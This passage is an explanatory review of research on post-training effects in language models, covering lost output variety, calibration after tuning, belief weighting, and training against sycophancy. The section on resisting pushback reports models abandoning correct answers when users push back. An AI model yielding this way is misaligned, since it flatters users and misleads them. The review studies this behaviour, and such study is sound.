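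Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which is harder to justify because different posts need different summaries. To see whether the reward model's preferences caused this, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model for each post and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries were at least as varied across posts, on the wording and embedding measures, as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety across posts.

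Strengthening the KL penalty lowered the quality of summaries, as expected, but also made summaries of the same post less varied. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, a stronger penalty should bring a model closer to the fine-tuned one, so these models had probably not reached that optimum.

The results may not extend to chatbots in general. In early tests on models trained to follow instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of complete outputs. Researchers who measure only one of these could attribute a loss of variety to the wrong stage of training.

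### Where variety falls in Olmo 3

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned from general text. The model they start from is the base model. The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, released a copy after every post-training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them.

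The copies come from three training routes. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models. Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources. Both types then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety.

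| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before any training on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO then removed little variety because little remained. That is only part of the explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety in Think (4 of 38 points, or 11%) than in Instruct (23 of 62, or 37%).

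Training reduced variety mainly in meaning. On prompts for stories, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Training therefore helps a reader who wants one good story, but a reader who asks for several will get stories that are much more alike.

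Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 points on school mathematics problems and by 32 on geometry, but variety hardly changed on most tasks. Users therefore can't restore the lost variety by switching off the reasoning.

All models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model's answers would probably have been more varied at 1.0, so the comparison may understate how much variety users of the trained models lose.

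### How much of the lost variety was error

Much of a base model's variety is useless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark. From base to chat, the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and its helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

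Lake and colleagues looked for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out on 50 other open-ended questions. Base model answers that contained a lot of this information were mostly unhelpful. The chat model tended to combine the useful points from several base model answers in a single reply, and it more often presented both sides of the controversial questions.

They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. A model that always presents both sides has zero entropy across samples, yet each user sees more views than before. This complicates the Olmo finding that Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, because answers that each covered several views would also look alike.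 Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared.

Combining answers works for explanations and advice but not for every task. A short story can't follow five different plots, and a program that acts on a model's answer needs a single decision.

For tasks with checkable answers, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate the entropy that disappears with errors from the entropy among correct responses. If $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on a problem, its total entropy is

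$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho) H^{-}$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct responses, $H^{-}$ is the entropy among wrong ones, and $h(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about whether a response is correct, which is at most 1 bit.

Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 2 bits and wrong ones 6 bits. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from 5.7 to 2.9 bits, even though the correct responses are as varied as before. If the entropy among correct responses also dropped to 0.5 bits, total entropy would fall further, to 1.5 bits. Only this second drop would be a loss of useful variety.

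Huang, Yan and colleagues found that entropy in a small Qwen model was usually several times as high among wrong responses as among correct ones, so some decline in total entropy is a normal result of better accuracy. They note that this can't explain why pass@k often falls. They also tested a KL penalty applied only to the distribution of correct responses. It preserved entropy among those responses, and accuracy improved more than with an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much entropy. Their measure counts responses as different whenever their text differs, so some of the entropy the penalty preserved may be only variation in wording.

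Karouzos and colleagues made a similar split with embeddings, by measuring variety again among correct answers alone. The share of the total decline that remained varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the decline that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

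So the lost variety was mostly error in some programming tasks but not in mathematics. The 83% figure is harder to interpret because a response counts as correct if it meets stated requirements, such as a required format, even if it is otherwise poor. Some of that narrowing may therefore be an improvement that the correctness check doesn't detect.

The variety that remains among correct answers also predicts how much voting helps. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without written reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting among 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, which covers many popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

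### Fewer solutions to the same problem

Measures of variety based on embeddings can count a reworded solution as a new one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. A checking program identifies which solution the model gave. In one type of problem, the model colours the points of a network, and each valid colouring is a separate solution.

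A simple count of distinct correct solutions can still mislead, because a model that is right more often has more chances to produce different ones. The researchers therefore use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. This is one minus the chance of agreement that a consistency reward would raise, calculated for correct answers only.

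Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four solutions. Another is always right but uses one solution 90% of the time and two others 5% each. In eight attempts, the first finds 1.3 distinct solutions on average and the second 1.7, so the second looks more varied. The first model's PCMD score is 0.75 and the second's is 0.19, which correctly shows that the second relies far more on one solution.

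The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three reinforcement learning methods on five types of problem, giving every correct solution the same reward. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In Python, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one method, this number fell as low as 22.

Large commercial models also concentrate on a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid colouring in all 1,024 attempts at one set of network problems, but 95.1% of pairs of its answers to the same problem used the same colouring. Even when asked 512 times, it found only between one and four solutions to Python problems that had several hundred on average. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of these commercial models to test, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration.

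This loss matters when a user finds the first solution impractical and asks for another, or when a program searches many samples for the best one. It doesn't affect someone who needs only one valid colouring.

Saving one example of each correct solution the model found, and training on all saved examples equally, prevented much of the loss. Unlike the bonus for rare answers in majority-vote training, this method rewards variety only among solutions that a checker has confirmed. On average across the five types of problem, it raised accuracy and PCMD and did better on both than eight other methods.

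### Default answers and steerability

A model that favours one view by default can still serve users with other views if it changes its answer when they ask. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training on one view weakens this ability, which they call steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring individual choice and one favouring the group.

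They fine-tuned three models toward one side of six such value differences, with separate runs for each side. Early in the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. The models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. Steerability fell under supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. With RLHF and DPO, it fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

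In a separate test, Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models mostly failed, and their performance declined along with steerability. After they trained the Llama models only on questions of this kind, test performance and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained defaults.

This shows that developers can restore steerability without giving up the default they want. It's weaker evidence that the models had lost any understanding of the other view. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so the repair may have partly taught the models how to handle that format. Some models could also argue for the opposing answer in their own words after they stopped choosing it from a list, although longer training weakened this ability too. Ordinary post-training mixes many values,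 so it should do less damage than these deliberately one-sided runs.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a penalty for departing from a mix of views that the developer chooses. The optimal model's mix then lies between the one ordinary RLHF would produce and this target. For example, if RLHF alone would give one view 99% of the time, the target is an even split between two views, and the two have equal weight, the model gives the favoured view about 91% of the time. In two preliminary tests, the penalty moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side on another value.

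### Similarity between models

Different models can give similar answers to the same prompt, so asking a second chatbot may add little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models each respond 50 times to 100 open-ended prompts, and gave detailed results for 25 of the models. When one model responded repeatedly to the same prompt, the average embedding similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

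Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how similar two different ideas for the same prompt would be. Jiang and colleagues compare their scores with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, and acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a better baseline from some of the same responses. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two responses can therefore score high just because both are on topic.

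Some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the original study's responses to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs that expressed different ideas. This ratio is rough because the original percentages seem to describe the average for each prompt, while the new ones describe individual pairs.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors for time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original study's responses by what they compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, so the description of two main clusters was wrong, but the models did have a very strong preference for one metaphor.

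People have also compared time to a river for centuries, and without human answers to the same prompts, neither study can establish whether models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The researchers also found that users can recover some variety through prompting. When the prompt asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

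### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 provided early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites it, along with studies up to 2025, for the same conclusion. One explanation in that literature is that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Another is that preference training suppresses alternative answers that might be right, which makes the remaining answer more probable.

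Newer open models still show the effect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), they grouped answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

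| Model, base → tuned | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong among answers with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 0.10 → 0.38 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 0.04 → 0.40 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 0.02 → 0.26 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 0.02 → 0.26 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 0.07 → 0.37 | 4% → 23% |

A well-calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time when its confidence is at least 95%. All five base models met this standard and none of the tuned models did. The error rate among these confident answers rose about 3- to 10-fold with tuning. Huang, Li and colleagues emphasize the 10- to 35-fold rise in the number of confident errors, but the error rate is a fairer measure because the tuned models also gave many more confident correct answers. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which explains only part of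 the rise in ECE.

The measure of confidence may exaggerate the effect. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so easily predicted words raise it. If a model answers in a ten-token sentence and gives a wrong one-token name a probability of 50% and every other token 99%, its confidence is 92%. A base model that answers with only the name, at the same probability, gets 50%.

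A control experiment suggests that the form of the prompt affects how many confident errors the tuned models make. When the researchers gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, without the usual chat formatting, 49 to 85% of the additional confident errors disappeared. This contradicts their statement that changes to the models' parameters account for the vast majority of the increase. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, but the exact ratios are unreliable because the paper gives two very different counts for the tuned Qwen3-8B (1,768 and 924).

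Loss of variety makes these errors harder to detect. In ten new samples, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. Disagreement between samples is a common warning sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. Checking whether a tuned model repeated itself was therefore almost no help in judging whether it was right.

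Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three methods of training Qwen3-4B on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning on correct answers uses a proper scoring rule and the other two methods don't. The DPO result may not apply to ordinary preference data, because the rejected responses were random wrong labels or, for two of the tasks, empty text.

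### What comparisons between training stages can show about causes

Comparing a base model with its chat version can show that post-training as a whole changed the model, as long as the prompts and scoring are equivalent. Comparing copies saved after each stage of post-training shows which stage the change happened in, but not what in that stage caused it.

Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 models shows that the loss of variety varies with the composition of the training data, but not that the data causes the loss. They make this weaker claim, but they also write several times that the composition determines or shapes the loss. No run changed the data alone. Think and Instruct learned from different data, but Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its preference pairs were different too.

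They also suggest removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, to preserve variety. But the reinforcement learning stages of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero kept so much more variety. RL-Zero skipped two stages and learned less, with 50 to 61% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. It may have kept some of its variety because training changed it less.

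Experiments that change one thing at a time give stronger evidence about causes. Dierking and colleagues varied the amount of one-sided training, and d'Aliberti and colleagues added saved solutions to otherwise matched runs. Huang, Li and colleagues limited how far DPO could raise one answer's score above another's, which cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. This shows that the objective contributes to overconfidence, but not how much of other models' overconfidence it causes.

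To separate the effects of training data and training method on variety in Olmo, researchers could train four copies of the same checkpoint, one for each combination of narrow or broad data with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They would compare the four models at equal accuracy, so that a model didn't look more varied just because it had learned less. Olmo's weights and training data are public, so researchers outside the original team could run this test.

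## Tests of whether trained models still respond to evidence

A model that gives the same answer in every sample may be justified in doing so. If a coin has landed heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses, "heads" is the best prediction for the next toss, and it remains the best prediction even if that toss lands tails. To find out whether a model is dogmatic, researchers have to give it evidence that should change its answer or the probability it assigns to that answer, then measure how much either changes.

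### One forecast, different amounts of evidence

How far a forecast should move depends on how much evidence it already rests on. Suppose that every possible rate of heads is equally likely before the first toss. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in 2 tosses gives 2/4, and 20 heads in 40 tosses give 21/42, so the forecast is 50% in both cases. Further heads should move the two forecasts by very different amounts:

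| Tosses so far | Forecast now | After 1 more head | After 3 more heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 50% | 3/5 = 60% | 5/7 = 71% |
| 20 heads in 40 | 50% | 22/43 = 51% | 24/45 = 53% |

Raising a forecast of heads from 50% to 53% after three more heads would be right for a model that had already seen 40 tosses, but much too small a change for one that had seen only 2. The first forecast alone isn't enough to tell how many tosses the model had seen.

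Sharpening can make a model respond too little or too much to evidence. Suppose a model rightly gives an answer a probability of 70%, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the answer should be divided by 20, which lowers its probability to 10%. Now suppose training has sharpened the original 70% to 98.6%. If it did so by adding a constant to the log-odds of that answer, the same evidence lowers the probability only to 78%. If it instead multiplied all the model's log-odds by five, the evidence lowers the probability from the same 98.6% to 0.002%.

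### Measuring belief weight

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content (what the model predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations the prediction counts for). They measured both in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a record listing every outcome or as a summary giving only the counts. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so a belief based on either should have a weight of 64.

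To find the actual weight, they added 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and fitted the model's new estimate to

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence, $\kappa$ is the share in the $m$ new tosses, and $a$ and $S$ measure how strongly each affects the estimate. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses count four times as much as 16 new ones, so $w$ is 16 × 4 = 64. If a model treats the two sets as equally important, $w$ is only 16.

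Across both ways of asking for the estimate, the nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when they were presented as a record and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. If half of the old tosses were heads and 75% of the new ones are, the estimate should rise from 50% to 55%. With a weight of 9 it would rise to 66%, and with a weight of 151 only to 52%.

A more direct test used six of the models and needed no regression. The researchers picked records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the tosses were added to a summary as when they were added to a record. In a fifth model, it moved 2.5 times as far when they were added to a record. Larger models did no better, with weights off by a factor of about 2.5 on average in the three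 largest and 2.1 in the others.

The weight given to a summary also depended on the question. For the largest model, a summary was worth 9 observations when the question was how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, and 25 when it was how likely heads was on the next toss. A single stubbornness score would hide this difference. When the prompt told models to assume a certain probability of heads and asked the first question, none revised that probability after new tosses. This stubbornness was correct, because tosses can't refute an instruction to assume something.

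When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models also followed totals they had miscounted, so the written number evidently determined the answer. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that a model keeps an answer but not the evidence behind it, and has to work out the weight of that evidence from the text each time. If so, written reasoning may correct some failures to update, with no further training.

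The study measures existing chat models and does not test consistency training, so it can't show whether a paraphrase loss or a majority-vote reward would raise or lower belief weight. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest a suitable experiment, which is to fine-tune two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble observations and the other directly on the probability. Researchers would then compare how the two models respond to contrary evidence.

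### Coherence with Bayes' theorem before post-training

Most questions have no formula for the right update, so Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare a model's updates with its own probabilities. In one example, the model predicts whether a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer "social observers". The researchers record the probability the model assigns to each name before and after this remark, and the probability it assigns to the remark when the speaker has already named one author or the other.

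For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the update that the model's own probabilities imply and the update it makes:

$$\text{BCC} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)},\;\; \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

Across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation, the reported BCC ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 15 billion parameters. Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the BCC and the logarithm of model size.

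A model can have a high BCC and still be dogmatic, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would have a perfect score of 1. The slope of actual against implied updates does reflect their size, and it was below 1 in every model, with reported values from 0.30 to 0.48. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a slope of 0.46. If that model starts at 50% and its own probabilities favour one author by 9 to 1, it should move to 90%, but with that slope it moves only to about 73%.

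Some of the shortfall may come from measurement, because random error in the implied updates flattens a fitted slope even when a model updates correctly on average. Imran and colleagues don't know what causes the shortfall, but they found that the slope was lower for remarks to which the model assigned a low probability.

These models were all pretrained, without fine-tuning or RLHF. A chat model that updates too little may therefore have acquired the fault in pretraining, and researchers can tell whether post-training made it worse only by comparing the model with its own base model.

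### The same models before and after post-training

In one comparison, post-training made most of the models respond more strongly to information in the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth hardly changed.

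For a text that looks equally likely to be human or AI, the probability of "AI" should go from 20% to 80%. The weakest of these responses would move it from about 48% to 52%, and the strongest from 0.4% to 99.6%. This looks like the case in which training enlarges all log-odds, since the post-trained models' log-odds also varied much more from text to text. The size of the effect also depended on wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the rise in log-odds fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first.

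Laubrock also put up to 16 labelled examples in the prompt. Most models became better at telling the texts apart, and neither base nor post-trained models consistently improved more. Two of five comparisons showed a reliable difference, one favouring the base model and the other the post-trained model. On this task, there is no sign that post-training generally weakened the ability to learn from examples.

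Post-training can also make a model more selective. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three small base models and their instruction-tuned versions false statements, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The statements appeared either in one short sentence or in a detailed passage. The table shows how often each model then gave the false answer.

| Model | Short statement, base → tuned | Detailed passage, base → tuned |
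|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 26% | 98% → 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% → 22% | 100% → 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% → 37% | 100% → 99% |

The tuned models were much harder to persuade with a bare assertion but still followed detailed accounts nearly every time. This isn't general dogmatism, but it isn't good judgment either, because the accounts were false and cited no better source. The accounts repeated the false claim and added details to it, so the models may have responded to repetition rather than to anything like evidence.

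The clearest sign of damage comes from tasks that require a model to learn something new from the prompt, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on such tasks. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. But on ordinary ability tests with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

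Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong prior beliefs that examples can't easily override, but they don't test this. Overconfidence explains at least part of the decline in performance. On one set of survey answers, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its average cross-entropy from 1.50 to 4.10. The tuned model chose the right answer almost as often, but when it chose a wrong one, it gave the right answer far too little probability. The scores are also averages over different numbers of examples. Measuring how much each further example improved the predictions would test responsiveness better.

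Pretrained language models don't come with known prior beliefs, so Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built models that do. They trained networks of about 11 million parameters on 9 million text games in which a player has to open a locked chest. The key normally works 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. If locks change in 5% of games, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

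$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

Reaching for the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for leaving the room.

| Failed attempts with the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Base model chooses the hammer | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

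The base models reproduced the correct probabilities almost exactly. Reinforcement learning made them switch less often when the evidence was too weak and more often when it was strong enough. They became better at the game but worse at expressing uncertainty, because training rewarded good decisions rather than accurate probabilities. Training with a proper scoring rule can have a different effect. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it made versions of Qwen3 combine separate pieces of evidence more consistently.

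### Training models to resist pushback

None of these comparisons isolates training meant to keep a model's answers stable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest by testing whether a model that learns to resist users also starts to resist evidence.

The test has two turns. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a note supporting the right one, presented either as plain reference material or as the user's own claim. The unsupported-yielding rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons under pressure. The rational-updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after seeing the note. The "Are you sure?" test of bias-augmented consistency training measured only the unsupported-yielding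 rate.

The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, PopQA (facts about little-known subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to check) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). Before any intervention, the four models had these average rates:

| Model | Yielding under pressure | Updating after a plain note | Updating after the user's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
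| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Every model updated 7 to 15 points less when the same note came from the user. The size of the update therefore depended on the source of the evidence as well as its content. Whether this is sensible depends on how reliable users are.

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model on one of three sets of preferences. In one set, the preferred response kept a correct answer under pressure. In another, it corrected a wrong answer after a note. A joint set combined both. The next table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions, in percentage points. Each updating column gives the change for plain notes first, then for the user's notes.

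| Dataset | Yielding, pressure training | Updating, pressure training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure reduced updating more than it reduced yielding. Before training, on the calibration questions that Ma and colleagues used to build the training data, the model gave up 91% of its right answers under pressure. It corrected 80% of its wrong answers after a plain note and 56% after a note from the user. If it started from similar rates on the held-out questions, then after training it still gave up about 58% of its right answers under pressure, but corrected only about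 26% of its wrong answers after a plain note and about 8% after a note from the user.

On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both resistance to pressure and updating, so increasing the first doesn't always reduce the second. Accuracy without feedback similarly rose by 7.8 points on PopQA and fell by 7.1 on EX-FEVER. Some broader damage may have contributed to the EX-FEVER result, but a 7-point drop in accuracy is much too small to explain a 50-point drop in updating.

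Training only on evidence could cause the opposite problem, making models yield more. On AQuA, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's updating after plain notes by 15.0 points but also raised yielding by 11.7 points.

Ma and colleagues call the trade-off recurring and count it in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset in which pressure training reduced yielding. The count includes small losses as well as large ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, where updating was practically unchanged for plain notes and fell by 3.0 points for the user's notes. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are much stronger evidence of a trade-off than the count.

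In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, joint training preserved most of the model's new resistance to pressure, and its updating rose slightly instead of collapsing. The earlier loss must therefore have come largely from preferences that rewarded the model for holding firm and never for changing its mind. But joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

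Three of those failures were on Qwen3-8B. Training this model to resist pressure also made it yield more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues attribute these results to the model starting with a low yielding rate and a high updating rate, but its average updating rate was the lowest of the four models. The low yielding rate may still have contributed, because they built the training data from each model's own behaviour, and a model that seldom yields provides few failures to learn from.

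### Shared components inside the model

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues estimated which parts of each network contributed most to yielding to pressure and which to updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads. The average changes in the network's activity after pressure and after evidence also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 in every combination of model and dataset.

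If the same components drive both behaviours, weakening them to stop one would also weaken the other. However, the comparison exaggerates how specific this overlap is. The researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second turn, so part of the overlap may come from receiving another message and answering again. A neutral second message, such as a remark about the weather, would have been a better baseline.

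Ma and colleagues tried to separate updating from yielding by adding a direction to the models' internal activity. They counted a setting as selective if it improved updating without increasing yielding. Removing what the directions for updating and yielding had in common raised the number of selective settings on TruthfulQA from 5 to 10 out of 36. Some separation therefore seems possible, but choosing the best of many settings makes the gains look more reliable than they are.

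The updating test also has a gap, because every note supported the right answer. A model that copied its answer from any note would score well, and the test would not show that it would copy answers from false notes too.

Finally, Ma and colleagues studied preference training on conversations in which users push back, not a paraphrase loss or training a model to copy its own answer to a cleaner prompt. Their results show that training for stability can make a model less responsive to evidence when the training data never reward a justified change. They did not test whether training for agreement across wordings has the same effect.

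### Whether lost variety weakens updating

The most direct link between collapse and ignored evidence comes from an artificial setting. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences produced by two hidden variables, then rewarded them for choosing any symbol from the right class. Only one variable determined the class. The other affected which symbols within that class the network preferred before the reward training, although all of them earned the same reward.

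With a KL penalty, the reference model's preferences among equally rewarded symbols should survive, because equal rewards leave its odds unchanged. If the odds between two such symbols are 9 to 1 after one history of symbols and 1 to 9 after another, the optimal model keeps both, and the networks trained with the penalty did too. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning made the networks use only one symbol from each class, whatever the history. They lost both their variety and their response to the second variable.

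The information was still in the network. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, a simple linear readout could recover the part relevant to predicting the next symbol 98% as well as before, while the second variable's influence on the network's choice had fallen to 15% of its original level. A model can represent evidence that has little effect on its answers. In this experiment that evidence made no difference to the reward, so the result doesn't show that collapse stops models from using evidence they need to answer correctly.

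The chest game shows how too little variety can prevent a model from learning a useful response. When the training games contained the right switch in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch after repeated failures. Training also cut the model's small chance of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half. The model almost never tried the hammer, so GRPO could not reward that choice, but it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

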